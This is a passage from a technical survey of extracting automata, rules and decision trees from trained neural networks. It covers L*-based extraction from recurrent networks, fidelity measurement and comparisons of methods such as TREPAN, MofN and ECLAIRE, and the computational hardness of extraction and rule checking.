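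An oracle built on a network can easily ensure that its counterexamples are genuine, since the network can classify any candidate. However, it cannot guarantee that it will never confirm a wrong DFA. If the network's language is regular and extraction stops too early, the resulting DFA therefore never has more states than the language requires.

### Testing with random strings

Angluin suggested replacing each equivalence query with a test on random strings. If the DFA and the oracle disagree on one of them, that string is the counterexample, and otherwise the learner accepts the DFA. For the i-th test, the number of strings is

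q(i) = (1/ε)·(ln(1/δ) + i·ln 2)

A DFA that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of strings passes this test with probability at most (1 − ε)^q(i), which is at most δ/2^i. These probabilities add up to at most δ over all the tests, so if L* stops, the final DFA has fidelity of at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = δ = 0.05, the first test uses 74 strings and the tenth uses 199.

Mayr and Yovine brought this approach to neural networks in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (2018). The method is purely pedagogical. Its guarantee, unlike the one for TREPAC's trees, holds even if no automaton the learner can produce matches the network exactly.

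The guarantee, like TREPAC's, covers only the sampled distribution. If a network accepts exactly one string of length 20, a DFA that rejects everything will almost certainly pass a test on random strings. Many practical languages pose the same problem, because random strings of letters and symbols are hardly ever valid email addresses or balanced expressions.

### Using the hidden states to find counterexamples

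Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, use the network's hidden states to search for counterexamples. They divide the state space into cells and explore it much as Giles and colleagues did, which gives a second, cruder automaton. They then compare this automaton with the DFA proposed by L* and, where the two differ, use the network to determine which is correct.

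1. Start with one cell that covers the whole state space.
2. Explore the cells and the proposed DFA in parallel, symbol by symbol, and note which DFA state goes with each cell.
3. If the network classifies a string differently from the DFA, return that string to L* as a counterexample.
4. If one cell goes with two different DFA states, find an ending that separates these states. Add it to the strings that led to the cell, and run the results through the network.
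5. If the network disagrees with the DFA on any of these longer strings, return it as a counterexample. Otherwise the network itself distinguishes the original strings, so the cell is too coarse. Split it and return to step 2.
6. If the exploration ends without a conflict, accept the DFA.

The method splits a cell by training a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. Each split adds one cell, however many hidden units the network has.

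The search can still accept a wrong DFA. Suppose a network has learned to count a's modulo 3, and L* proposes the two-state DFA from the first closed table. The hidden states after the empty string and after "a" start in the same cell, but the two strings lead to different DFA states. The network also distinguishes the two strings, so the method splits the cell. If the hidden state after "aa" then falls into the same cell as the one after "a", the search does not continue from "aa", so it never reaches "aaa" and accepts the wrong DFA.

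Weiss and colleagues reduce this risk by making the first split much finer. They divide the space along the ten dimensions that differ most, which gives up to 1,024 cells and would probably separate "a" from "aa". They also give the oracle one accepted and one rejected string to check against every proposed DFA.

The method is therefore partly eclectic, because L* uses only the network's outputs while the oracle also examines hidden states. A poor division of the hidden states into cells can make the oracle miss a counterexample or slow the search, but it cannot add a spurious state to the DFA, because the oracle checks every counterexample against the network. In methods that read the automaton directly from the cells, a poor division can add spurious states.

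### Results on regular languages

Weiss and colleagues worked with GRUs and LSTMs, on which k-means clustering had done badly. They trained one two-layer GRU with 100 hidden units per layer on each of the seven Tomita languages, and recovered the correct automaton for every language in under two seconds. Wang and colleagues had used clustering and extracted no correct automata from GRUs for languages 5 and 6. The two groups trained different networks, but the result suggests that GRUs can learn these languages and that clustering caused at least part of the earlier failure.

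The next targets were random languages with three or five symbols, whose smallest DFAs had five or ten states. Extraction was limited to 30 seconds per network, and for 36 of the 54 networks it finished in time and recovered exactly the language the network had been trained on. Of the nine GRUs trained on ten-state languages with three symbols, eight gave automata with 10 or 11 states and one gave an automaton with 155. Average fidelity was at least 99.8% at every string length tested, up to 1,000 symbols.

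The oracle mistakenly accepted a two-state DFA for one LSTM trained on a five-state language. This error lowered the average fidelity for the LSTM's group of three networks to about 93%.

Dividing each hidden unit's range into two equal intervals did much worse. After 1,000 seconds, this method had not produced a complete automaton for any of the nine GRUs. The unfinished automata often had more than 60,000 states and could process almost no strings of length 1,000.

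To compare with random sampling, Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on balanced parentheses with letters scattered among them. Both networks classified all of their roughly 44,700 training strings correctly. The researchers then ran L* on each network for up to 400 seconds, once with each kind of oracle. The table gives the last DFA's fidelity on the training strings and the nesting depth up to which it was correct.

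| | GRU, hidden states | GRU, random strings | LSTM, hidden states | LSTM, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 99.98% | 87.12% | 99.98% | 94.19% |
| Nesting depth | 8 | 2 | 8 | 3 |

For the GRU, the search through hidden states found ten counterexamples, each within 11 seconds. Random sampling found only two. A k-means extraction with up to 100 clusters approximated the right behaviour only up to depth 3 and accepted some unbalanced strings.

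The comparison puts random sampling at a disadvantage because random strings rarely contain balanced parentheses. Weiss and colleagues made their unbalanced training strings by slightly altering balanced ones, and a sampler that generated strings this way might have found more counterexamples.

### Errors in networks with perfect test scores

One of the GRU's ten counterexamples was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted. Extraction found more such errors in three other networks, each of which had classified all its training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly.

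| Network and task | Training strings | States in last automaton | A wrongly accepted string |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, simple email addresses | 40,000 | 134 | 25.net |
| LSTM, digits 1 to 5 in order among letters | 20,000 | 118 | aca11 |
| GRU, lists in a simplified JSON format | 20,000 | 441 | [0,F |

For the email network, the search found the counterexample "25.net" in 1.6 seconds, while random sampling found none in 400 seconds beyond the one it started with. K-means produced an automaton that rejected every string. L* could not describe this network well either. Its 134-state automaton was barely better than chance on the training strings, and the next refinement ran out of time.

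The digits task shows how an automaton can become harder to read as it describes the network more faithfully. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the correct automaton for the task. The oracle took another 85 seconds to find "aca11", which the network accepts although its only digit is 1. L* then kept adding states to account for such errors. When time ran out, the automaton had 118 states and agreed with the network on more than 99.9% of the sampled strings at each length.

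L* does not tolerate noise, so it treats every accidental error of the network as part of the language. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that when a network has generalised badly, extraction is very slow and returns large automata. In those cases the counterexamples are the most useful output.

### Languages that no DFA recognises

No DFA recognises balanced parentheses, because the language is not regular. If a network recognised it perfectly, every DFA that L* proposed would be wrong, and a good oracle would keep finding counterexamples. In these experiments, nearly all the DFAs in the series L* proposed were correct up to some nesting depth, and each counterexample typically raised that depth by one. A person can recognise the pattern in this series, although no single DFA expresses it.

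A learner can also use a richer kind of description, such as a visibly pushdown grammar. These grammars describe nested structures in which every symbol has a fixed role: it opens a level, closes a level or does neither. An earlier method, VPL*, learns them from recurrent networks by writing each string as a tree and applying a version of L* for trees. In each tree, an opening bracket has two branches, one for what it encloses and one for its closing bracket and whatever follows.

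VPL* finds counterexamples partly by searching through the network's hidden states. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) replaces this search with tests on random trees, using the same formula as above for the number of samples. This version works on any classifier that accepts or rejects strings, including transformers.

They also noticed that VPL* records every badly nested string as rejected without running it through the network. It would therefore have missed the GRU's error on unbalanced parentheses. Their version queries these strings, and if the network accepts even one, its language is not of the assumed type. On an artificial target that accepts everything, VPL* learned a tree automaton with two states, while the new version learned one with 21. For all 18 targets, the grammars from the two versions agreed on every well-nested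 tree in a sample of 2,000.

### Networks that output probabilities

Many recurrent networks assign a probability to a string instead of accepting or rejecting it. A natural way to describe such a network is a weighted automaton, which has a number on each transition. To find a string's value, one multiplies the numbers along each of the string's paths and adds the products. For example, a one-state automaton with weights of 0.5 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.2 for stopping gives "ab" the probability 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03.

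The observation table then contains numbers, and two rows no longer have to be identical to share a state. If one prefix has the row (0.4, 0.1) and another has (0.2, 0.05), the second row is half the first, so the automaton can represent it with a transition of weight 0.5 to the existing state. In general, a row needs a new state only if it is not a weighted sum of existing rows. A network's probabilities seldom fit such sums exactly, so extraction has to allow some error, and the size of the automaton depends on how much error is allowed.

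Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2020) use regression on a recurrent network's hidden states to help extract weighted automata. Wei, Zhang and Sun have extracted weighted automata from networks for natural language.

### Merging states without an oracle

Merrill and Tsilivis use state merging, which requires no equivalence queries. In the worked example, their method would start with a chain of four states for the string "aaa". If the network's hidden state after "aaa" is similar to its initial hidden state, merging the first and last states of the chain produces the correct cycle of three.

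*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) applies a strict version of this idea to a network trained on parity, merging two strings only if they lead to exactly the same hidden state. Such merges are always safe, because the two strings still share a hidden state after the same symbols are added to both. Kolen's objection applies if the hidden states are merely similar, because small differences can grow as the network reads more symbols. L* avoids this problem by adding the same endings to both strings and comparing the network's outputs, but it needs many more queries.

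Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, also learn automata without equivalence queries. Their lattice automata can handle infinite alphabets, which matters because real recurrent networks often take vectors of decimal numbers as input. L* needs a finite alphabet because its table has a row for every symbol after every prefix.

### Transducers and register automata

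Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, build transducers, automata that output text as they read a string rather than only accepting or rejecting it. One of their tasks is inflection, such as turning "run" and a set of grammatical tags into "runs". They train an Elman network to predict each piece of output, then cluster its hidden states and choose transitions much as Wang and colleagues did. If a cluster has conflicting transitions, they split it with a classifier, an idea from Weiss and colleagues.

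The training strings do not cover every transition, so Ginn and colleagues run additional artificial strings through the network and record its outputs. During training, they also penalize the recurrent weights to encourage hidden states to settle around fixed points. They train the network to produce output at every step because training it only to accept or reject strings did not separate the states well enough on real data.

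The extracted transducers were more accurate at inflection than those from two classical learning algorithms in every listed language except Swahili. They were as accurate as transducers that linguistics students had written by hand for Cebuano (86.5%) and Tajik (93.8%), but much less accurate for Tagalog (38.3% against 77.8%). Writing a transducer by hand takes an expert about forty hours. These figures measure accuracy on the task, not fidelity to the network.

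In *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) still treat the network as a black box, but they extract a register automaton, which can store a few numbers and compare later inputs with them. One of their examples recognises rising share prices by storing the last low, the last high and the previous price. It accepts the sequence 0, −1, 5, 3, 7, 9, 6, 8 because the highs (5 and 9) and the lows (−1, 3 and 6) both rise. A DFA would first have to group the prices into a fixed set of ranges, which could make these comparisons impossible.

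The method uses local search to find a small automaton that fits the network's outputs, then tests the automaton's fidelity on fresh samples. Next, it checks whether a small change to an input can change the automaton's output. This check is exact for the automaton and includes changes that lengthen or shorten the input. If the method finds such a change, it runs the changed input through the network. If the network's output also changes, the method has found a real weakness in the network. Otherwise, the automaton was wrong about the changed input, and the method revises the automaton.

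## How is fidelity measured, and which approach scores higher?

A fidelity score depends on which inputs researchers use to compare the network with the extracted description, so scores from different studies are rarely directly comparable.

### The choice of inputs

Take the rule "y if x1 and x2" as a description of the five-input unit. It goes wrong in two situations, both with x1 true. If x2 and x5 are true and x3 is false, the rule gives 1 and the unit gives 0. If x3 is true and x2 and x5 are false, the rule gives 0 and the unit gives 1. So

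fidelity = 1 − P(x1=1, x2=1, x3=0, x5=1) − P(x1=1, x2=0, x3=1, x5=0)

If all 32 inputs are equally likely, each probability is 1/16, which gives a fidelity of 87.5%. Suppose instead that x1 and x5 are always true, x3 is always false, and x2 is true half the time. The unit's net input is then −3 or −7, so the unit is always off. The rule predicts that it is on half the time, so fidelity is 50%. If x5 were always false, fidelity would be 100%, even though the rule and the unit are the same.

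Craven measured fidelity on real examples that TREPAN had not seen during extraction. Towell and Shavlik used training examples, which MofN had already used to delete groups of weights and retrain the biases, so their scores may be somewhat too high. Even held-out examples only represent the conditions under which the data was collected. Simplified transformers now raise the same problem, because they can match the original model on familiar kinds of input but fail to match it on new ones.

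A description with perfect fidelity on real data can also use the wrong features. Suppose x4 always equals x1 in the available data. Even though x4 has a weight of zero in the unit, the description "x4 and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not x5}" would have a fidelity of 100% on that data, but only 75% on uniformly drawn inputs.

*CGXplain* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023) checks for this problem by comparing the ranking of features by importance in the extracted rules with their ranking under SHAP and LIME, two standard methods for estimating how much each feature contributed to a network's individual decisions. The check is useful, but only as reliable as those estimates.

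### Where the disagreements fall

A single fidelity percentage doesn't show which inputs the extracted description and the network disagree on. Towell and Shavlik reported separate figures for examples the network classified correctly and those it classified incorrectly.

| Probability that the rules match the network | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MofN, splice junctions | 0.95 | 0.31 |
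| MofN, promoters | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| SUBSET, splice junctions | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| SUBSET, promoters | 0.90 | 0.24 |

(They also give MofN an overall fidelity of 99% on promoters, which does not fit these figures, since an average of 0.98 and 0.10 cannot be higher than 0.98.)

MofN's rules reproduced few of the network's errors. The promoter task has only two classes, so rules that disagree with a wrong answer must give the right one, and MofN's rules corrected about nine in ten errors there. SUBSET's rules were less faithful overall but reproduced more of the errors.

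MofN's overall fidelity on splice junctions was 93%, which implies that the network was wrong on only about 3% of the training examples, so the figures for errors rest on few cases. They still matter to someone checking a network for mistakes, because a description that reproduced none of those errors could have a fidelity of 97%.

Disagreements can also be concentrated on close decisions. Craven found this with a network that Crites and Barto had trained to control lifts in a simulated ten-storey building with four cars. The network's inputs include which call buttons people have pushed and where the other cars are. It estimates the long-run value of stopping and of continuing, and the car takes the action with the higher value.

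Craven recorded 16,623 of the network's decisions over 30 simulated hours in which all passengers were travelling down. From these, TREPAN extracted a tree with four tests and 14 references to features. In a fresh run with the same kind of traffic, the tree chose the same action as the network in 89.4% of states. Its fidelity was 90.8% when some passengers travelled up and 91.9% with twice as much upward traffic, although the recorded decisions included neither traffic pattern.

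When the tree and the network disagreed, the network's values for stopping and continuing were usually almost equal. The tree nearly always chose the better action when the difference was clear. Craven suggested adding a third class, "either", so that a tree could show which decisions were close.

The network controlled the lifts in all these tests. A tree controlling them would sometimes act differently from the network and so could reach states that the network rarely reaches, where the tree's fidelity might be lower.

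Craven's other example was a network that Weigend and colleagues trained to predict the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. TREPAN described only whether the network predicted a rise or a fall for the next day. A tree with one test had a fidelity of nearly 80%, and further tests hardly improved it. Yet when Craven simulated trading on the predictions over 216 days, the profits from a tree with five tests closely followed those from the network. The best tree learned directly from the data had 78 tests and earned about ten percentage points less.

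Craven's explanation was that many of the network's predictions were close to zero, so small differences decided whether they counted as a rise or a fall. The accuracy figures support this. The network was right on 61.6% of days and the tree on 60.6%, a difference of about two days. At 80% fidelity, they disagreed on about 43 days, and exactly one of them was right each time. The network must therefore have been right on only about half of those days, which is no better than chance.

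The trading result covers a single period, and none of the differences in accuracy between the methods were statistically significant. But both studies show that a fidelity score can understate how useful a description is for some purposes, because it counts a disagreement over a near tie as much as one over a clear choice. The ordinary score is still relevant to someone who needs to predict each decision.

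### MofN and TREPAN on the same networks

Craven also compared MofN, a decompositional method, with TREPAN, a pedagogical one, on the same networks. Craven trained the networks with soft weight-sharing to produce the clusters of weights that MofN needs.

| | NETtalk | Promoters |
|---|---|---|
| MofN fidelity | 91.5% | 89.3% |
| TREPAN fidelity | 92.1% | 91.7% |
| MofN accuracy | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| TREPAN accuracy | 84.8% | 89.1% |
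| Network accuracy | 87.0% | 92.1% |

The only statistically significant difference between TREPAN and MofN was in fidelity on promoters. TREPAN's descriptions were much shorter on NETtalk, with about 72 feature references compared with more than 600 for MofN. On promoters, both methods used about 120.

The comparison favoured MofN in one respect, because the networks had been trained to suit it. Neither method had a more expressive language, since both methods produce m-of-n conditions. However, Craven had developed both TREPAN and this version of MofN, regarded TREPAN as the better successor, and used the same two datasets in other tests of TREPAN. The promoter dataset contained only 468 sequences, so TREPAN's lead of 2.4 points amounts to about 11 of them.

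The comparison shows that a method with access only to a network's outputs can match one that uses its weights, even on networks prepared for the weight-based method. It is too narrow to establish that pedagogical methods are more faithful in general, because both datasets have only discrete features and the networks had at most one hidden layer.

How a network was trained may affect fidelity about as much as the choice between these two methods. TREPAN's fidelity to ordinary networks trained on the same problems was 91.0% for NETtalk and 89.1% for promoters, 1.1 and 2.6 points lower than its fidelity to the networks trained with soft weight-sharing.

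### Later comparisons

*Building Credit-Risk Evaluation Expert Systems Using Neural Network Rule Extraction* compares four methods on three credit-scoring datasets. Two decompositional methods, NeuroRule and Neurolinear, and the pedagogical method TREPAN all produced very concise rule sets or trees with high accuracy, so neither approach had a clear advantage.

More recent studies used networks with several hidden layers. In *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) introduced a decompositional method called ECLAIRE. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE learns rules that predict the network's output from that layer's activations. It then learns a second set of rules that predict, from the network's inputs, when the conditions of each rule in the first set hold. They compared ECLAIRE with a simple pedagogical method, which relabels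 the training examples with the network's answers and trains C5.0, the successor to C4.5, on them.

ECLAIRE and this baseline differ in more than their access to the network. Hemker and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by using the same rule learner with and without the hidden layers. The learner uses linear programming to search for a small set of short rules. The pedagogical version, CGX-ped, learns rules that predict the network's outputs from its inputs. The decompositional version, CGX-dec, starts with those rules and uses the hidden layers to learn where the rules are wrong. It adds a new rule only if the rule increases fidelity.

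The table gives the fidelity of all four methods. The first two columns come from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' tests and the last two from Hemker and colleagues', so the two pairs of columns are for different networks.

| Task | C5.0 (pedagogical) | ECLAIRE (decompositional) | CGX-ped | CGX-dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, an artificial problem | 53.0% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| MAGIC, telescope data | 85.4% | 87.4% | 90.4% | 91.5% |
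| Breast cancer, receptor status | 93.0% | 94.7% | 93.7% | 94.7% |
| Breast cancer, tumour type | 89.3% | 89.4% | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| MiniBooNE, particle physics | 94.1% | 94.6% | – | – |
| Recognising letters | 60.3% | 55.7% | – | – |
| FICO, loan repayment | – | – | 91.1% | 92.4% |

(Hemker and colleagues also tested C5.0 and ECLAIRE on FICO, but their fidelity and accuracy figures for these two methods appear to be swapped. As printed, ECLAIRE's rules would be right 84.9% of the time, although the network itself was right only a little over 70% of the time.)

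The largest gap is on XOR, where each example consists of ten random numbers between 0 and 1 and belongs to the class if exactly one of the first two rounds to 1. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had expected hidden layers to help here, and ECLAIRE did far better than C5.0. But C5.0 chooses one test at a time, and neither of the first two numbers predicts the class on its own, so it found no useful first test and returned no rules beyond a default class. CGX-ped, which also had no access to the hidden layers, reached 92.4%. C5.0 therefore failed because of how it searches, not because it lacked information about the network's internals.

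On the other tasks, ECLAIRE was at most 2 points more faithful than C5.0, and on letters it was less faithful. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that ECLAIRE's fidelity on letters rose to 64.7%, higher than C5.0's, when it also learned rules directly from the inputs. Two older decompositional methods, DeepRED and REM-D, were less faithful than C5.0 on four of the six tasks. On letters they matched the network only about 4% of the time, about as often as random guessing among 26 letters would.

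ECLAIRE also needed more rules on every task. On MiniBooNE, it averaged 1,485 rules and C5.0 averaged 151, while their fidelity differed by half a point.

In Hemker and colleagues' comparison, using the hidden layers added between 0 and 1.3 points of fidelity. The gain was largest on FICO, where the network was least accurate, and there was none on XOR. They concluded that decompositional methods are most useful on hard tasks and that pedagogical methods are sufficient for easy ones. This is plausible, but they tested only five datasets, and FICO was the only one where the gain was clearly larger than the variation between runs. On MAGIC, the most faithful method was RIPPER, an older rule learner trained on the network's answers. It reached 91.9% fidelity but needed 152 rules, compared with about 7 for CGX-dec.

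The scores for tumour type are less impressive than they look, because 91.3% of the patients have the same type. A rule that always named this type would be right more often than any of the extracted rule sets in either study. It might also match the network about 90% of the time without explaining how the network recognises the rarer type. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore also compared the rule sets by AUC, which measures how well a classifier separates the two classes regardless of how common each is. ECLAIRE scored 77.4% and C5.0 72.5%, so ECLAIRE's rules separated the types better, although the two methods had almost the same fidelity.

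None of the pedagogical methods in these two studies queried the network on artificial inputs. Such queries are one of the main advantages of the pedagogical approach, and they clearly raised TREPAN's fidelity on three of Craven's six problems. Their absence may explain part of the decompositional methods' small lead.

### Fidelity and accuracy

The most accurate rules are not always the most faithful. Zhou showed why with a test example that the network gets wrong. If the rules give the network's answer, they lose accuracy, and if they give the correct answer, they lose fidelity. An algorithm that Zhou and colleagues had published in 2003 produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy in one configuration, and with moderate fidelity and high accuracy in another.

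Several researchers had also extracted rules that were more accurate than the network. Making such rules more faithful eventually makes them less accurate, because rules with 100% fidelity have exactly the network's accuracy.

Because of this conflict, Zhou wanted researchers to drop one of the two measures, depending on their purpose. In rule extraction *using* neural networks, the network is only a tool for finding good rules about a problem, so a rule that corrects its errors is an improvement. In rule extraction *for* neural networks, the aim is to explain the network, so rules that are more accurate than the network are undesirable because they do not show how it behaves.

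By this reasoning, MofN's rules for splice junctions described DNA well but were a poor guide to the network's mistakes. By contrast, CGX-dec's rules for FICO were right about only 71.4% of loan applicants but matched the network on 92.4%, so they describe a mediocre network fairly well.

The conflict Zhou described between fidelity and accuracy arises only on inputs that the network gets wrong, and it does not explain most of the fidelity that extraction loses. In Craven's comparison, TREPAN's trees disagreed with the networks on 8.3% of the promoter test sequences and were 3.0 points less accurate. With two classes, exactly one of the two is right whenever they disagree, so the networks were right and the trees wrong on about 5.65% of the sequences, and the reverse was true on about 2.65%. Only the second group involves the conflict. In the first, correcting the tree would have increased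 both fidelity and accuracy.

The same figures imply that the trees reproduced about two-thirds of the networks' errors. Towell and Shavlik reported only one in ten for MofN on promoters, but they used different networks and measured agreement on training examples.

### Size and human readers

High fidelity is easy to achieve if the extracted description can be any size. The full rule list in *NN2Rules* matches the network on every input because the method converts the entire network into rules. A subset of those rules is less faithful, but on most datasets it still matches the network more often than the simplified TREPAN used for comparison. The first few rules account for most of the fidelity. Comparing fidelity therefore means little without also comparing how easily people can understand the descriptions.

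Researchers usually estimate comprehensibility by size. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) says the literature generally assumes that fewer rules are easier to understand. Craven defended using size by citing psychological studies in which people preferred simple concepts, but he claimed only that smaller descriptions are easier to understand when they are in the same language and other things are equal.

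The size of a description also depends on its format. Craven's TREPAN trees for NETtalk contained 71.7 references to features on average. Rewritten as rules, the same trees contained 337 conditions, because a test at the root has to appear in every rule. On promoters, TREPAN's descriptions are about as long as MofN's when measured by references in the trees, but nearly twice as long when measured by conditions in the rules.

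The 2021 survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* cites a finding that people can readily interpret a model that uses no more than seven pieces of information. Few of the descriptions discussed here meet that limit. Even the small tree for the lifts refers to features 14 times. But *What makes classification trees comprehensible* warns that treating comprehensibility as a matter of complexity alone can produce oversimplified models that are neither accurate nor easy to understand.

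Few studies have tested human readers directly. The best known is *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), by Huysmans and colleagues. According to *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), participants solved credit-scoring problems more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables, in which exactly one entry applies to each case, than with decision trees, propositional rules or oblique rules. The format of a description therefore matters, and counting rules or nodes does not measure its effect.

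In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 non-expert users to compare decision trees with rule lists and concluded that the trees were easier to understand.

Bastani and colleagues found that a larger description can be easier to use. They showed people a 31-node tree extracted from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk, and a much shorter rule list for the same forest. People answered questions about the tree at least as accurately as questions about the list, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02, 46 samples). All the participants were familiar with programming, so other readers might have more trouble with a tree of this size.

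This experiment tested whether people could use the extracted model, not whether they could predict the original one. Because the exchange-rate tree has low fidelity, someone who understood it perfectly would still mispredict the network's output on about one day in five.

How well people understand a tree also depends on what they already know. A later version of TREPAN chooses features with the help of an ontology, a formal description of how the concepts in a field are related. In tests on examples from finance and medicine, people understood its trees better than those from the standard version, and the trees were almost as faithful to the networks.

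## Why did extraction become harder as networks grew?

Craven distinguished two meanings of scalability. One is how much longer extraction takes as a problem gains features and a network gains units and weights. The other is how much longer the extracted description becomes. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, an oblique rule that repeats a unit's weights takes no computation to extract but is as long as the list of weights.

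### The number of possible rules

Computing time was the more obvious problem for methods that search for rules. There are 3^n possible conjunctive rules over n Boolean inputs, or 2^n for a single unit once the signs of its weights are known.

The promoter networks take a DNA sequence of 57 nucleotides, with four input units for each position, so they have 228 inputs. This gives about 10^109 possible conjunctive rules for the network and 10^69 for a single hidden unit. Testing the smaller set at a billion rules per second would take about 10^52 years.

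Many of these rules are redundant, since each position contains exactly one nucleotide. Rules differ in meaning only if they allow different nucleotides at some position, and each position has 15 possible non-empty sets of allowed nucleotides. Across 57 positions, this still leaves 15^57, or about 10^67, different rules.

Searching in a clever order helps surprisingly little. According to Craven, Sethi and Yoo showed that starting with the largest weights, and skipping rules that cannot succeed, reduces the number of rules to the order of

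2^n · √(2/(πn))

For 228 inputs, that is a reduction by a factor of about 19.

Limiting the length of the rules helps much more. With at most four conditions per rule, there are about 1.8 billion possible rules for the network and 112 million for a hidden unit. But such a search cannot find longer rules, and the promoter networks gave weight to many positions.

These numbers rule out an exhaustive search, but some methods did not need one. Alexander and Mozer compared a unit's weights with templates for m-of-n rules and found the best match by considering on the order of n² templates, or about 52,000 for 228 inputs. Their method is fast because it assumes that units are either on or off and that each represents something meaningful. Thrun's interval analysis makes much weaker assumptions but has no efficient way to search for rules. Craven saw a general pattern in which the methods that applied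 to the most networks scaled worst.

### TREPAN's cost per node

TREPAN avoids the search through conjunctive rules by growing a tree from the network's answers. Craven showed that the time needed to expand one node is at most of the order of

m² · n³ · v²

Here m is the number of inputs used to choose the test, n is the number of features, and v is the largest number of values that any discrete feature can take (or 2 if all features are continuous). The bound is the product of three quantities:

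- Scoring one m-of-n test takes up to m·n·v steps, because each of the m inputs may have to be checked against n·v conditions.
- At each stage of the search there are up to m·n ways to change the test, because a continuous feature can have as many as m different thresholds.
- The search can have up to n·v stages, because each stage may add another condition.

The bound on TREPAN's steps grows with the cube of the number of features, so doubling the features multiplies it by eight. For the promoter problem, with 10,000 inputs and 57 features of four values each, the bound is about 3 × 10^14 steps, ignoring constant factors. The actual number is lower because discrete features need no thresholds and the search usually stops early. If TREPAN uses only single-feature tests, the bound falls to d·m²·n, where d is the node's depth in the tree, m is the number of inputs and n is the number of features.

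The number of weights affects only the time the network takes to answer a query, which Craven treated as constant, so it does not appear in either formula. This was reasonable for small networks, but a query to a large language model takes far more computation.

### Why cheap nodes do not guarantee a small tree

The bound applies to one node, and a faithful tree may need an enormous number of nodes. For example, a network with 20 Boolean inputs can detect whether an odd number of them are true using a single hidden layer of 20 threshold units. The first unit is on if at least one input is true, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output unit alternately adds and subtracts their activations. The network has 441 weights and biases, fewer than most of Craven's networks had.

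A tree with single-feature tests needs 2^20 leaves, or about a million, to match this network exactly. If a path skips even one feature, the network is on for exactly half of the inputs that reach the leaf at its end, so a tree with 31 tests would be barely more faithful than guessing. An m-of-n test such as "at least 10 of the 20" helps only slightly, with a fidelity of 59%.

Craven also looked for guarantees in computational learning theory, which studies how much data and computation a learner needs. No efficient algorithm was known for learning decision trees in general, but there were three relevant partial results:

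- Ehrenfeucht and Haussler had an efficient algorithm for Boolean features if the tree's *rank* is fixed. Rank measures how fully a tree branches, and a complete tree of depth 20 has rank 20. The running time grows exponentially with rank, and nobody knows in advance what rank a network will require.
- Bshouty's algorithm, which uses queries, has no such restriction. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the smallest tree that matches the network exactly. That tree can be huge even when a small one would be a good approximation, and the algorithm returns a circuit of "and" and "or" operations instead of a tree.
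- T2, by Auer and colleagues, finds the most accurate tree with two levels of tests. With d levels, the cost is of the order of n^d · m^(d−1) · log m.

Craven thought extraction should produce the most faithful description of a given size, and T2 comes closest to this. But with 57 features and 10,000 examples, going from two tree levels to five multiplies the computation required by almost 2 × 10^17. Two levels are often too few, and T2 was more accurate than C4.5 on only 5 of 15 problems.

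TREPAN's design rests on Craven's conjecture that many networks have no description that is both concise and perfectly faithful. It therefore grows its trees greedily and lets the user limit their size. If the conjecture is right, a larger or more complicated network need not produce larger trees, but the trees may be less faithful to it.

### Hardness results

Golea showed in 1996 that extraction is in many cases NP-hard. According to Zhou, Golea also showed that learning rules directly from the data is often NP-hard.

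The NP-hardness result rules out a fast extraction method that always succeeds, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. We can conclude little from it about the networks people train, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case and an approximate description may be good enough. It is also no reason to ignore the network and learn rules from the data, since that problem is hard too.

Even checking an extracted rule can be hard. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) studied networks of ReLU units, which are now much more common than sigmoids. A ReLU unit outputs its net input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Wurm proved that deciding whether a rule holds for every input is co-NP-complete, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP. The result covers propositional, oblique and m-of-n rules. It also holds for networks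 of threshold units whose weights and biases are all −1, 0 or 1.

The proof turns a logical formula into a network. The formula is a list of clauses such as "x1 or not x2 or x3", and deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies all of them is a standard NP-complete problem.

1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. One hidden value is positive only if the input is above 0.5, and another is positive only if it is below 0.5. They stand for the variable and its negation, and they are never both positive.
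2. For each clause, the network adds the three corresponding values and caps the sum at 1.
3. With q clauses, the output is the sum of the clause values minus (q − 1), or 0 if that is negative. It reaches 1 only if every clause has the value 1.

The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is true of this network exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. A fast method for checking rules would therefore also quickly determine whether such a formula can be satisfied.

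Refuting a false rule requires finding an input that breaks it. This is easy within a region of inputs that activate the same ReLU units, because the network's output there is a linear function of its inputs, and linear programming can find a counterexample if one exists. But with H hidden units, there may be up to 2^H combinations of active and inactive units to try.

Gallant's and Thrun's tests never accepted a false rule. Wurm's result implies that, unless P = NP, any polynomial-time test with this property must fail to confirm some true rules about ReLU networks. This helps to explain why Thrun's interval analysis missed correct rules. Better engineering can only reduce the number of such failures.

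Wurm also considered whether a set of rules contradicts itself and whether it determines an output for every input. For ReLU networks, answering these questions is at least as hard as checking a rule. Decision trees avoid both problems because every input reaches exactly one leaf.

### When the description grows and the function does not
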